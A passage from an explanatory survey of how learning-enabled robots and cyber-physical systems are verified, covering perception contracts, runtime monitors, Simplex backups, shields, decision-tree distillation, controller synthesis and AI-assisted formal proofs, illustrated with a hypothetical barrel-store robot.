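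The proof about the controller covers every output that the contract allows, but a contract built from data may not cover everything the camera will encounter. Suppose tests suggest that 99% of the barrel robot's distance estimates are within 0.4 metres, and the proof needs ten good estimates in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad estimate is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If they are fully correlated, it is 1%. Correlation lowers the risk here, but it raised the risk when the robot needed only one correct report out of ten, so independence is not always the cautious assumption.

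An *inverse* perception contract uses an estimate to predict its likely error. The barrel robot might learn that an estimate of 5 metres is usually accurate to 0.3 metres in good light but only to 1.5 metres in dim light, and slow down when the light is dim. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* reports that later components could use these error estimates to compensate for poor perception. But the error estimates are also learned, so engineers have to check them too.

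### Neuro-symbolic designs

The barrel robot is a simple neuro-symbolic system, since a network turns images into facts and explicit rules act on them. Other designs divide the work differently. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, use a classification with three types:

- **Learning for reasoning:** A network turns raw data into symbols, or narrows down the options, for a symbolic problem-solver.
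- **Reasoning for learning:** A network does most of the work, and symbolic rules guide its training or restrict what it can do.
- **Learning-reasoning:** The two parts work together, each using the other's output.

The survey found that existing methods are partly sufficient for checking the learned and symbolic parts separately, but some designs need modified or new methods. This suggests that adding rules to a network doesn't automatically make it easier to verify. Rules help most when they control something that matters to safety and have clearly defined inputs.

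*NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design for vehicles, with separate specifications for each of three layers. The lowest layer combines sensor data, and its specifications might require it to locate things to within 0.1 metres. The middle layer builds a map. The top layer records relationships such as "pedestrian crossing road", and its specifications might rule out a pedestrian and a car occupying the same space. The only results so far come from a preliminary study in which logical descriptions of videos helped to train a network that extracts such relationships. The network beat existing methods on three datasets. This is evidence about training, and the paper presents most of the design as a six-step plan for future work.

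### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) extends these ideas to robots that use large general-purpose models. It proposes the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, which combines a way of structuring the robot with testing, verification and safeguards that operate while the robot runs.

The general-purpose model mainly helps build a *symbolic world model* and doesn't control the robot directly. The world model is an explicit record of objects, their properties and their relations in space and time. Planning software works from this record, and engineers can also use it to write requirements, design tests and check contracts.

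Much of the proposal is about what information one component should pass to the next. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", the perception component should give the evidence for the label, where and when it applies, how uncertain it is, and the conditions in which such labels are reliable. If it can't identify an object, it should report "unknown".

The barrel robot's planner receives a yes or no for `person_ahead`. A dirty camera would probably produce "no", and the robot would drive. The designers could add a third value, "unknown", and a rule that the robot stops when the planner receives it. The planner would then have 12 combinations of inputs instead of 8, which a model checker could still search easily. The robot would also stop more often, so its owner would have to keep the camera clean.

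The contracts in this proposal can also express uncertainty. A detector's contract might state an error bound that changes with distance or lighting, along with the data and assumptions that the bound rests on. Anyone relying on the bound can then see when it no longer applies.

Zheng and colleagues explicitly present their proposal as a research agenda. They cite working examples of many of its parts. For example, researchers have verified a learned emergency braking controller together with a model of the vehicle, and a tool called TARGET turns traffic rules into structured specifications and then into simulated tests. But the paper does not show the whole stack working on one robot. It lists two open problems: how to combine evidence from different components, and how uncertainty passes from one component to the next. The proposal depends on solving both, so for now it is more useful as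 a guide to designing a robot than as a method for showing that one is safe.

Its suggested order of work seems sensible. Researchers would start with tasks whose results a program can check, then learn to combine evidence for whole systems, and only then aim for certification. Verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model would remain a long-term challenge, but people could use these models safely before it is solved.

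### What gets lost between pixels, objects and rules

When a robot is split into parts, information can change meaning as it passes between them, as in Leahy and colleagues' example of a car that must stop for pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Perception may leave a pedestrian out of the world model, turn an uncertain relationship into a definite fact, or attach an action to the wrong physical coordinates. The planner can then reason correctly from an inaccurate world model.

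Meaning can get lost even between two formal languages. One contract for the rover in the nuclear store required it to inspect each point that it reached. In AJPF's language, the "inspect" action didn't include the point being inspected. An agent could therefore skip inspecting point 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting point 5. The researchers noticed this and added a check based on the agent's beliefs about which points it had inspected. If experts can lose the meaning of a short logical rule, a system could plausibly lose the meaning of a camera image.

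An unsplit system can misunderstand the world too, and its mistakes are harder to find. With an explicit world model, testers can compare the model's list of people in the aisle with the people actually there. They can make such comparisons at every boundary and use the failures to improve the contracts. Zheng and colleagues accept that this testing will remain necessary wherever nobody can prove that a symbol matches the physical world. Clear boundaries make lost meaning easier to detect, but engineers still need good test data.

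### Adding up unlike evidence

The evidence for a split system may include a proof, a thousand simulations and an engineer's opinion of some code, and there is no agreed way to combine them. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that confidence rises when engineers use several methods on the same component. In their example, the planner and the agent could each be tested, simulated and formally verified, while detection was only tested.

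That seems right for a single component, but it doesn't hold for a chain of components. A third kind of evidence about the barrel robot's planner doesn't reduce the risk that the detector misses someone.

Engineers can combine evidence fairly easily when it consists of probabilities. The chance that at least one component fails is never more than the sum of the components' separate chances of failing, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose tests show, each with 95% confidence, that the detector misses at most 1 person in 10,000 and that the brakes fail in at most 1 encounter in 100,000. If the planner's proof is valid, the combined risk is at most 1.1 in 10,000 encounters. The confidence falls to 90%, because either estimate could be wrong.

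This answers part of the objection. But the calculation still needs a number for each component, and nobody knows what number to assign to a code review or to the chance that a proof left out something important.

Zheng and colleagues argue for keeping each piece of evidence separate and showing what it depends on, rather than reducing all the evidence to a single confidence score. Engineers sometimes do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Farrell and colleagues describe how the developers of an underwater vehicle used assurance-case diagrams to break down its main goal of following a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. Such diagrams make missing evidence easier to spot, but a regulator still has to decide whether the whole argument is strong enough, and two regulators could reasonably disagree.

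### Systems with nowhere to split

Some learned systems, such as the driving networks that Ghalan and colleagues tested, turn camera images directly into commands. Such an *end-to-end* system has no explicit representation of a person ahead, so engineers can't write a contract between perception and decision-making.

These systems may also perform better. A detector that reports only "person" or "no person" discards information that could help the decision. An end-to-end network might learn to slow down when it sees a shadow moving behind a barrel, before any person is visible. The size of any advantage probably depends on the task, but a company whose robots work better without a split has little reason to add one.

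The perception component could pass on more than a yes-or-no answer. For example, it could report a moving shadow as a possible person, with a position and a degree of uncertainty. This would keep some of the information that a yes-or-no answer loses, but only for clues that the designers thought to include.

Another option is to split the problem at a different point. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) leave the controller whole and mathematically link the system's physical state to the images its camera could capture. Verification tools that work with quantities such as position can then enclose everywhere the system might go. The researchers proved that the method is sound and tried it on standard control problems. It suits changes that geometry can describe, such as a shift in viewpoint. A barrel store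 would also need a model of how people look when they are partly hidden, which is much harder to provide.

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and restrict what its commands can do. A small program might block any command that would take the barrel robot too close to an obstacle, or switch to a simpler controller. That program would still need its own way of locating obstacles and would have to act while the robot was moving.

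## Monitors and backup controllers that act while the system runs

The second proposed remedy is to leave the complex part of a system unverified and add a smaller part that watches it and steps in when it is about to do something dangerous. Engineers then have to verify only the smaller part. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. A learned controller can propose any action, but it reaches the motors only while certain safety conditions hold.

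### Turning a formula into a monitor

The simplest version is a runtime monitor, which only reports problems. One of the barrel robot's rules is that it must never drive while it believes a person is ahead. Engineers can turn this rule into a monitor in four steps:

1. They write the rule in temporal logic.
2. A tool translates the formula into a small state machine and attaches a verdict to each state.
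3. The tool adds code that intercepts messages between the robot's components.
4. Each message moves the machine to its next state, and the monitor reports the verdict for that state.

This monitor starts with the verdict "satisfied so far". If the messages ever show the robot driving while it believes a person is ahead, the verdict changes to "violated" and stays that way, because nothing the robot does later can undo the violation.

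Some rules are harder to monitor than others. If a rule requires the robot to stop *eventually* after a person appears, the monitor can't report a violation while the robot is running, because the robot might still stop a moment later. If the rule sets a deadline of 0.2 seconds, then once the deadline passes, the monitor can report whether the robot complied. So engineers may have to make a requirement more precise before they can monitor it.

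A monitor checks only the current run, so it avoids the enormous searches that slow down model checkers. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) describes the drawback as limited coverage of the system's possible executions. If a planner has a fault that appears only when the battery is low, the monitor won't reveal it until the battery runs low.

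### A debris-removing arm and a warehouse robot

*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) applies monitors to the debris-removing arm mentioned earlier. The team wrote the arm's 20 requirements in a restricted form of English that a NASA tool translates into temporal logic, and built monitors for eight of them. They used Dafny for the software that picks a grasping point. They checked three other requirements informally, for example by placing the camera half a metre from the target themselves.

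The arm met its requirements in simulation, but on the physical testbed the monitors reported two violations. The arm's safety mode prevented it from pulling the target the required 0.3 metres, and the gripper could not always reach the required force of 180 newtons. The researchers changed the requirements, reducing the minimum pull to 0.2 metres and accepting any force between 100 and 180 newtons. This was reasonable, since 180 newtons was the most the gripper could produce, but it shows that a bad requirement can cause an alarm even when the robot is not faulty.

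The researchers then introduced one fault, a grip of only 40 newtons. The target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations. This shows that the monitors worked, but it is weak evidence of how many faults they would catch, because the researchers tried only one and chose it to break a requirement that a monitor was checking. The monitors also read log files after the run, so they couldn't have prevented the slip. A live monitor might not have prevented it either, because the target slipped right after the low force reading.

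Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition*, monitored a robot in a simulated warehouse. ARIAC is a contest run by NIST in which robots collect parts to fill orders. The scoring ignored how they did it, so a robot could hit a simulated worker and still get full marks. The researchers added a monitor for the minimum separation distance in ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people:

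*d*_min = *k*_H (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *k*_R *t*₁ + *B* + *δ*

Here *k*_H and *k*_R are the speeds of the human and the robot, *t*₁ is the time needed to sense the person and signal the robot to stop, *t*₂ is the time the robot takes to stop, *B* is the distance it covers while stopping, and *δ* is an extra margin. The researchers set *t*₁ to 1 second, *t*₂ to 1.5 seconds, *B* to zero and *δ* to 2.6 metres. If the robot and the person both move at 2 metres per second, the minimum distance is 5 + 2 + 0 + 2.6 = 9.6 metres. (A stopping distance of zero is odd for a robot that takes 1.5 seconds to stop, though the margin may be meant to cover it.)

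The monitor received speeds and distances 100 times a second and logged an error when a sample robot was about to hit a worker. But the simulator supplied exact positions, so the study didn't test what happens when a sensor misses someone. The monitor also did nothing to stop the robot. Both studies used a tool called ROSMonitoring, and *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) covers enforcement as well as monitoring.

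### Switching to a simple backup

The Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, adds a response to the alarm. It pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, and works like this:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the command went ahead.
3. If it could, the system carries out the command.
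4. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over.

The barrel robot's backup controller might only brake. On the wet floor from earlier, the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If the monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot travels another 0.4 metres before slowing down. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the robot is at least 2.4 metres from a person standing still. If the person is walking towards the robot at 2 metres per second, the distance rises to 6.8 metres, because the person covers 4.4 metres in the 2.2 seconds before the robot stops.

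*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short safety proof for a version of this design. Every command the system carries out has either passed the monitor's check or come from the backup. If the check never approves an unsafe command and the backup always has a safe one, every command carried out is safe. The argument doesn't depend on the complex controller, which could even be sending random commands.

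For the barrel robot, this requires three things. The monitor has to measure the robot's surroundings accurately. If it overestimates the distance to a person by 1 metre, it will switch when the real gap is only 1.4 metres. A safe action also has to be available, which it won't be if someone steps out from behind a barrel 1 metre ahead. And the switch has to happen in time. If the response takes 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, the robot needs 3 metres, so a switch at 2.4 metres is too late.

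### When the monitor shares the robot's camera

The first requirement is the hardest to meet. If the monitor detects people with the same camera network as the planner, it misses everyone the network misses. If the network missed 1 person in 10,000, the robot would still hit 1 person in 10,000, however carefully engineers had verified the monitor and the brakes.

A separate sensor can help a lot. If it misses 1 person in 1,000 and its misses are independent of the camera's, both miss the same person only once in 10 million encounters. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a barrel can hide someone from both sensors.

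Bansal and colleagues prove more generally that a safety layer loses its original guarantee if it uses any learned component that also feeds the system's obstacle detector, because a single fault there can affect both. Their safety layer therefore has its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar (distance measurements from laser pulses) and geometry instead of a neural network. It is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For example, if *k* were 0.05 and *b* were 0.1 metres, it would find a person lying on the floor, 0.3 metres high, from up to 4 metres away, which is far enough for a robot that needs 2.4 metres to stop.

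They tested the design in 60 runs in a driving simulator. To imitate the learned driver missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed in every run, while the cars with a safety layer never did. None of the protected cars finished the route, however, because each run ended once the car had braked to a stop.

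The other runs placed the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, out of the car's way. In an example run, a car with an earlier version of the safety layer still braked hard and got stuck. The new version used the learned driver's estimate of the lane boundaries, eased off the throttle and finished the route. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this estimate makes the system slightly less robust, because the estimate can be wrong too. Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and the obstacles don't move, although it still holds for obstacles moving away from the car. In the barrel store, the assumption about obstacles would fail as soon as someone walked towards the robot.

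### Removing unsafe actions

A *shield* restricts what a controller can do without replacing it. Researchers developed shields mainly for reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error will sooner or later try something harmful. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the method in a grid world where an agent has to cross a slippery floor without ending up in lava:

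1. Software builds a model of the world, with the possible states, the actions and the probability of each outcome.
2. It calculates the risk of reaching lava for each action in each state.
3. It removes the actions whose risk is above a chosen limit.
4. The agent chooses from the actions that remain, both in training and afterwards.

If the agent's preferred action is allowed, the shield does not change it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a shielded agent.

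Small risks add up over a run, so limiting the risk of each action doesn't automatically limit the risk of the whole run. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by giving each run a total risk budget. The shield tracks the remaining budget and allows only choices that fit within it.

They also address the problem that the true probabilities are usually unknown. Suppose the barrel robot has driven round a certain blind corner 100 times without a collision. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, so a shield using it would allow the manoeuvre. But a 95% confidence interval of the kind they use runs from zero to 3.6%, so a cautious shield with a limit of 1% would block it. After 1,000 trips without a collision, the upper end falls to about 0.4% and the cautious shield would allow it.

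The researchers compared the two kinds of shield in two versions each of three environments: a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. They estimated the probabilities using 10 to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. The cautious shields met the safety target whenever the researchers could build them. But agents with these shields earned lower rewards when there were few samples, and in one version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were not enough to build a cautious shield. Shields based on simple estimates often allowed high rewards but frequently missed the safety target when samples were small or moderate.

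This is good evidence for taking uncertainty into account, but weaker evidence about rare accidents, because each safety figure came from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs. The samples also came from a simulator of the same environment in which the agent was tested, whereas a real robot's shield would depend on how well its data matched the world. Farrell and colleagues' workshop report lists producing correct and useful models of the environment as a current challenge for shields.

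### Checking a neural certificate during operation

A monitor needs some way to work out whether the system can still be kept safe. For a robot approaching a stationary obstacle, a simple formula is enough. If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate, the formula is:

*b* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

This is the distance that would remain if the robot braked immediately. At 5 metres and 2 metres per second on the wet floor, *b* is 3 metres. During braking, *d* and *v*²/(2*a*) shrink at the same rate, so *b* stays constant. A robot that starts braking while *b* is zero or more therefore can't hit the obstacle (again ignoring delays).

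A *barrier function* is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system's motion can never take it from nonnegative to negative. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to act as the barrier function, called a *neural certificate*. But the trained network may not meet these conditions, so someone has to verify it, and checking every possible state can take too long.

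*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that checks a neural certificate only for states the system might reach soon. At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a set period, given the limits on its controls. If that region includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the certificate's conditions in the part of the region around the safety boundary. If any condition fails, it raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe response. Each check must finish before the next reading arrives, and the monitor must look slightly further ahead than the time the fail-safe response needs.

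The experiments simulated a satellite approaching another satellite, with a new control command every 0.1 seconds. An existing tool verified two small certificates in 50 and 253 seconds, found a third faulty in 6 seconds, and reached no result on a fourth within two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for each of the four, well below the 0.1 seconds between commands.

The number of warnings also depended heavily on how far ahead the monitor looked. For the faulty certificate, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated approaches when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Some of the extra warnings may have been about places where the satellite would never have gone, and if every warning ended the approach, more than half of the approaches would be abandoned. But looking only 4 seconds ahead might leave the fail-safe too little time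 to work. Henzinger and colleagues describe this trade-off as a fundamental problem for monitors in general.

Their method still uses a model of the satellite to predict where it could go. If a thruster is blocked and the model doesn't account for it, both the prediction and the guarantee could be wrong.

### After the alarm

A monitor that detects a violation doesn't determine what the system should do about it. In the ARIAC study, the 2.6-metre margin applies even when nobody is moving, so a robot that stopped 2 metres from a worker would still be breaking the rule, but moving away might make things worse.

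Stopping can also be dangerous. The barrel robot might stop in front of a fire exit, and a satellite approaching another has no brakes. Zheng and colleagues mention other backups, such as hovering, aborting the task or continuing at a restricted speed. Engineers can also provide several backups. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that follows a path. Their system chooses among verified controllers according to the situation. They tested it in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot, and report that it stayed safe when they introduced faults.

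Someone then has to verify the choice between backups too. This is usually easier, because the choice may depend on only a few facts, such as whether the robot is blocking an exit. A model checker can try every combination of these facts, as AJPF did for the planner. But no backup can help once every available action is dangerous, so the monitor has to act before then.

The monitor's own code could be wrong too. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor, written in the proof language Lean, for robots that work with people. Machine-checked proofs show that the monitor prevents unsafe actions from continuing and intervenes no more than necessary. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs cover, so there is no separate program that might differ from the verified one. The paper demonstrates the monitor on a single assembly task, and it has not yet been tested on a physical robot.

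### The cost of caution

Cautious monitors make robots less useful. If the barrel robot had to keep 9.6 metres from anyone walking, it might rarely get down an aisle during working hours. A Simplex design has a similar problem, because the complex controller can act freely only in situations from which engineers have proven the backup can recover. If they can prove this for only a small set of situations, the backup will take over when it doesn't need to.

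One way to reduce this drawback is to prove more about the backup. Jäger and colleagues do this by calculating the safe region for the current situation instead of using one fixed region for every situation. Another way is to check the backup's behaviour while the system runs, which lets engineers use a more capable backup that they couldn't verify beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* with neural networks that control groups of F-16 aircraft. They proved that the overall design prevents collisions, even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands.

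Better measurements also help. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere a robot and a nearby person could move. These methods can let the robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away, but they need continuous measurements of the person's position. A less cautious monitor therefore often depends more on perception, which is the part engineers find hardest to verify.

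### Whether violations will be rare

A month without alarms from a monitor shows that the robot broke none of the monitored rules that month, but not that violations will be rare next month, when there may be new staff or different lighting. A robot that needs its backup controller every few minutes may be safe but is probably not worth using.

Monitoring can still make the statistical problem easier. Suppose the barrel robot's backup takes over once every 100 hours and fails to prevent a collision in 1 of every 10,000 takeovers. That results in 1 accident per million hours, the limit used earlier. The owner can measure how often the backup takes over within a few months. To check its failure rate, engineers would need about 2,500 hours of staged emergencies, as in the earlier test of the detector, instead of 3 million hours of ordinary operation. But the staged emergencies have to resemble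 real ones, and the calculation doesn't include collisions with people the monitor never detects.

Engineers can also monitor the assumptions behind their proofs. The earlier cruise control proof, for example, assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. Dennis describes a method that uses one formal description of such assumptions to generate both the simulated environment for the proof and a monitor that checks whether the real environment meets them. Her team removed the software's ability to override an unsafe driver, then ran the program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. The monitor correctly reported that an assumption had failed.

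For the barrel robot, a monitor could check the braking assumption every time the robot slows down. If it measured 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 1, the robot would need 4.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and the 2.4-metre rule would no longer be safe. The robot could then limit itself to 1.4 metres per second, so that it would stop in about 2.2 metres. The monitor would also warn the owner about the floor before anyone was in danger.

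Some assumptions are much harder to monitor. The robot can measure its own braking, but it can't easily check whether its sensors have missed someone. Comparing the camera with the lidar would reveal people whom only one of them detects. Someone hidden from both wouldn't trigger an alarm, and neither the planner nor the backup would brake for them.

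## Replacing learned parts with provable ones and using AI to write proofs

Contracts and monitors leave a robot's neural networks as they are. Engineers can also replace a network with something easier to verify, or use AI to reduce the work of writing proofs. Both approaches have worked well, mostly on problems that people already knew how to specify.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

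Suppose a network decides whether the barrel robot drives on or brakes, given its distance from the nearest person and a few other measurements. A *decision tree* can make the same decision through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one measurement with a cutoff. Copying a trained network's behaviour into a simpler form like this is called *policy distillation*.

A well-known method is VIPER, from Bastani and colleagues' *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). For the barrel robot, it would work like this:

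1. Run the network and record each situation it meets and the action it chooses.
2. Train a tree to make the same choices.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree gets into.
4. Add these records to the data, train a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is needed because the tree's mistakes can lead it into situations that the network never met.

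VIPER also concentrates on situations where a mistake would be expensive. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight of a situation *s* as:

weight(*s*) = V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

V is the total reward expected if the network makes its own choice, and Q is the reward expected after taking action *a* instead. The weight is V minus the lowest Q among all possible actions, so it measures how much reward the worst action would lose. Suppose a person is 3 metres ahead, and braking is worth 10 points while driving on is worth −990. The weight is 1,000. In an empty aisle, driving might be worth 10 and braking 8, for a weight of 2. If both situations are equally common in the data, VIPER trains on the first 500 times as often.

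Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on versions of the video game Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. The trees performed as well as the original networks, and the researchers proved that one of them never loses a toy version of Pong. Their verification algorithm also found a case that violated correctness. The problems were small, and the tree received quantities such as positions and speeds instead of images.

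Trees are also easy to repair. Suppose the barrel robot needs 3 metres of clearance, and its tree drives on at 2 metres per second when the nearest person is at least 3 metres away and otherwise brakes. If the tree makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, it will drive on when someone is 3.2 metres away, and if that person is moving towards the robot, the gap could be only 2.8 metres by the next decision. A verifier would find this case quickly, and engineers could fix it by changing the cutoff to 3.4 metres. They would probably have to retrain a network and start its verification again.

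*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than an earlier method's but still don't give the best performance for their size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they can grow too deep for a person to follow. A tree with 20 levels of tests can have about a million endpoints. Software might still be able to check them all, but much of the benefit of a readable tree would be gone. The 2024 paper also notes that VIPER handles only a fixed list of actions, so it can't choose a steering angle from a continuous range.

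The person detector most needs replacing, but it is a poor candidate for distillation into a decision tree. A tree that tests one measurement at a time would have to test single pixels, and the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether someone is kneeling behind a barrel. Distillation therefore helps mainly with decisions and control, where a network's inputs have a physical meaning.

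### Building a controller from its specification

Engineers can also skip training and have software build the controller directly from a specification. Manganaris and colleagues call this *formal synthesis*, which produces programs that are correct by construction. Researchers first applied it to digital circuits and ordinary programs, then to programs that continuously respond to their surroundings, and by 2009 to robot controllers.

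Synthesis for a robot works like solving a board game in which the surroundings are the opponent. Suppose the barrel robot chooses each turn whether to drive on or brake. Braking takes one turn, and the gap to a person can shrink by up to 2 metres in any turn when the robot is moving. The robot must be stationary by the time anyone reaches it.

| Gap | If the robot drives on | If the robot brakes |
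|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | It may hit the person | It may hit the person |
| 2 metres | It may hit the person | It stops in time |
| 3 metres | The gap may fall to 1 metre | It stops in time |
| 4 metres or more | The gap stays at 2 metres or more | It stops in time |

The software marks a gap of 1 metre as lost, because neither action is safe. It then rules out driving on at 3 metres, because that could reduce the gap to 1 metre. The resulting controller brakes at 2 or 3 metres and may brake or drive on at 4 metres or more. If the synthesis software is correct, nobody has to verify the controller afterwards.

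The table also shows that no controller can protect someone who steps out 1 metre ahead. Model checking might show that one planner fails in this case, but synthesis shows that every planner would. The owner then has to slow the robot down, change the store's layout or assume that nobody appears that close.

The main drawback is computing time. Model checking can take time that grows exponentially with the length of a temporal-logic rule, but synthesis can take time that grows doubly exponentially. For a length of 5, exponential growth gives 2^5, or 32, while doubly exponential growth gives 2^32, or about 4 billion. Restricted forms of the logic take much less time, but they limit what engineers can require. A synthesised controller also has to allow for the worst possible behaviour of its surroundings, so it may brake more often than a trained one, and it can only be as good as its specification.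 Luckcuck claims more modestly that generating code from a formal design can help to minimise the chance of introducing faults during development.

A compromise is to train a network using the specification. In *signal temporal logic*, which deals with quantities that vary over time, a formula can return a score as well as true or false. If the robot must always stay 0.5 metres from people, a run whose closest approach was 0.8 metres scores 0.3, and one that came within 0.2 metres scores −0.3. Training can then raise the score. This could make a network safer, but a high score in training doesn't prove that the network will meet the specification in new situations.

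### What was proved about 123 libraries

The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, is a standard example of how much work proof used to take. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At 220 working days a year, that is about two lines of verified code per person per day. The compiler CompCert needed less proof for its size, but its proofs are still eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

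Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks, as part of a collaboration with the start-up Theorem.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what Claude proved about 239 existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether any causes a crash. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all.

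The proofs are about a model of a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program under Linux with a fixed amount of memory. The guarantee doesn't cover multithreaded programs, code loaded while the program runs, hardware faults, or bugs that don't cause a crash. For example, an image library that always returned a blank picture would pass unless its fuzz test checked the picture.

The comparison with seL4 is therefore a bit unfair. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is much harder than showing that it doesn't crash. The comparison also sets elapsed time ("a few weeks") against total work (20 person-years). But even allowing generously for both differences, the reduction in effort looks very large.

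The proofs themselves are enormous. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. That is three times the length of the whole seL4 proof for one fairly small program. (A billion lines is the figure in Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), which may count the work differently.)

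Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In those cases, the proof applies to the patched code. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct, so the method doesn't always succeed.

Other results suggest this was not a one-off. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave language models 423 specifications and asked them to write code for each, with a proof that the code met the specification. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of them, with up to 50 calls to the model per task. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built and verified a version of the compression library zlib. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents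 a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors. Like Anthropic, Leip's team worked on compiled code, so the result doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler.

AI-written proofs could make it practical to verify the code that passes messages between the barrel robot's components, which AJPF's proof about the planner left out. However, robots usually run many components at once, and Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded programs. Engineers might also prove that the detector's code never crashes, but the detector could still miss people.

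### Why an untrusted AI can write a proof

Language models can be useful for writing proofs even though they make mistakes, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. For example, 89 × 97 = 8,633 proves that 8,633 is not prime. Finding those factors takes some searching, but anyone can check the multiplication, and the proof is equally valid whether the factors came from a mathematician or a random guess.

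Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean work on the same principle. Each has a small *kernel*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a short list of logical rules. When the kernel rejects a proof, the AI tries again. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof one of the best uses for language models, because an invented step wastes time but does no other harm. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand.

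People still have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine closely. They also have to trust the statement that the AI proved and the definitions in that statement. The kernel will accept the proof even if the model of the processor is wrong or the theorem is weaker than its title suggests.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many with computer-checked proofs. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 checked files (13%) did not state the theorem that their paper claimed. Requirements for robots are usually less precise than mathematical statements, so mismatches between the formal statement and the intended one could easily be more common there.

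### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee from programs to everything an AI system does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide this collectively.
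- A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof, a proven limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more reliable with more computation.

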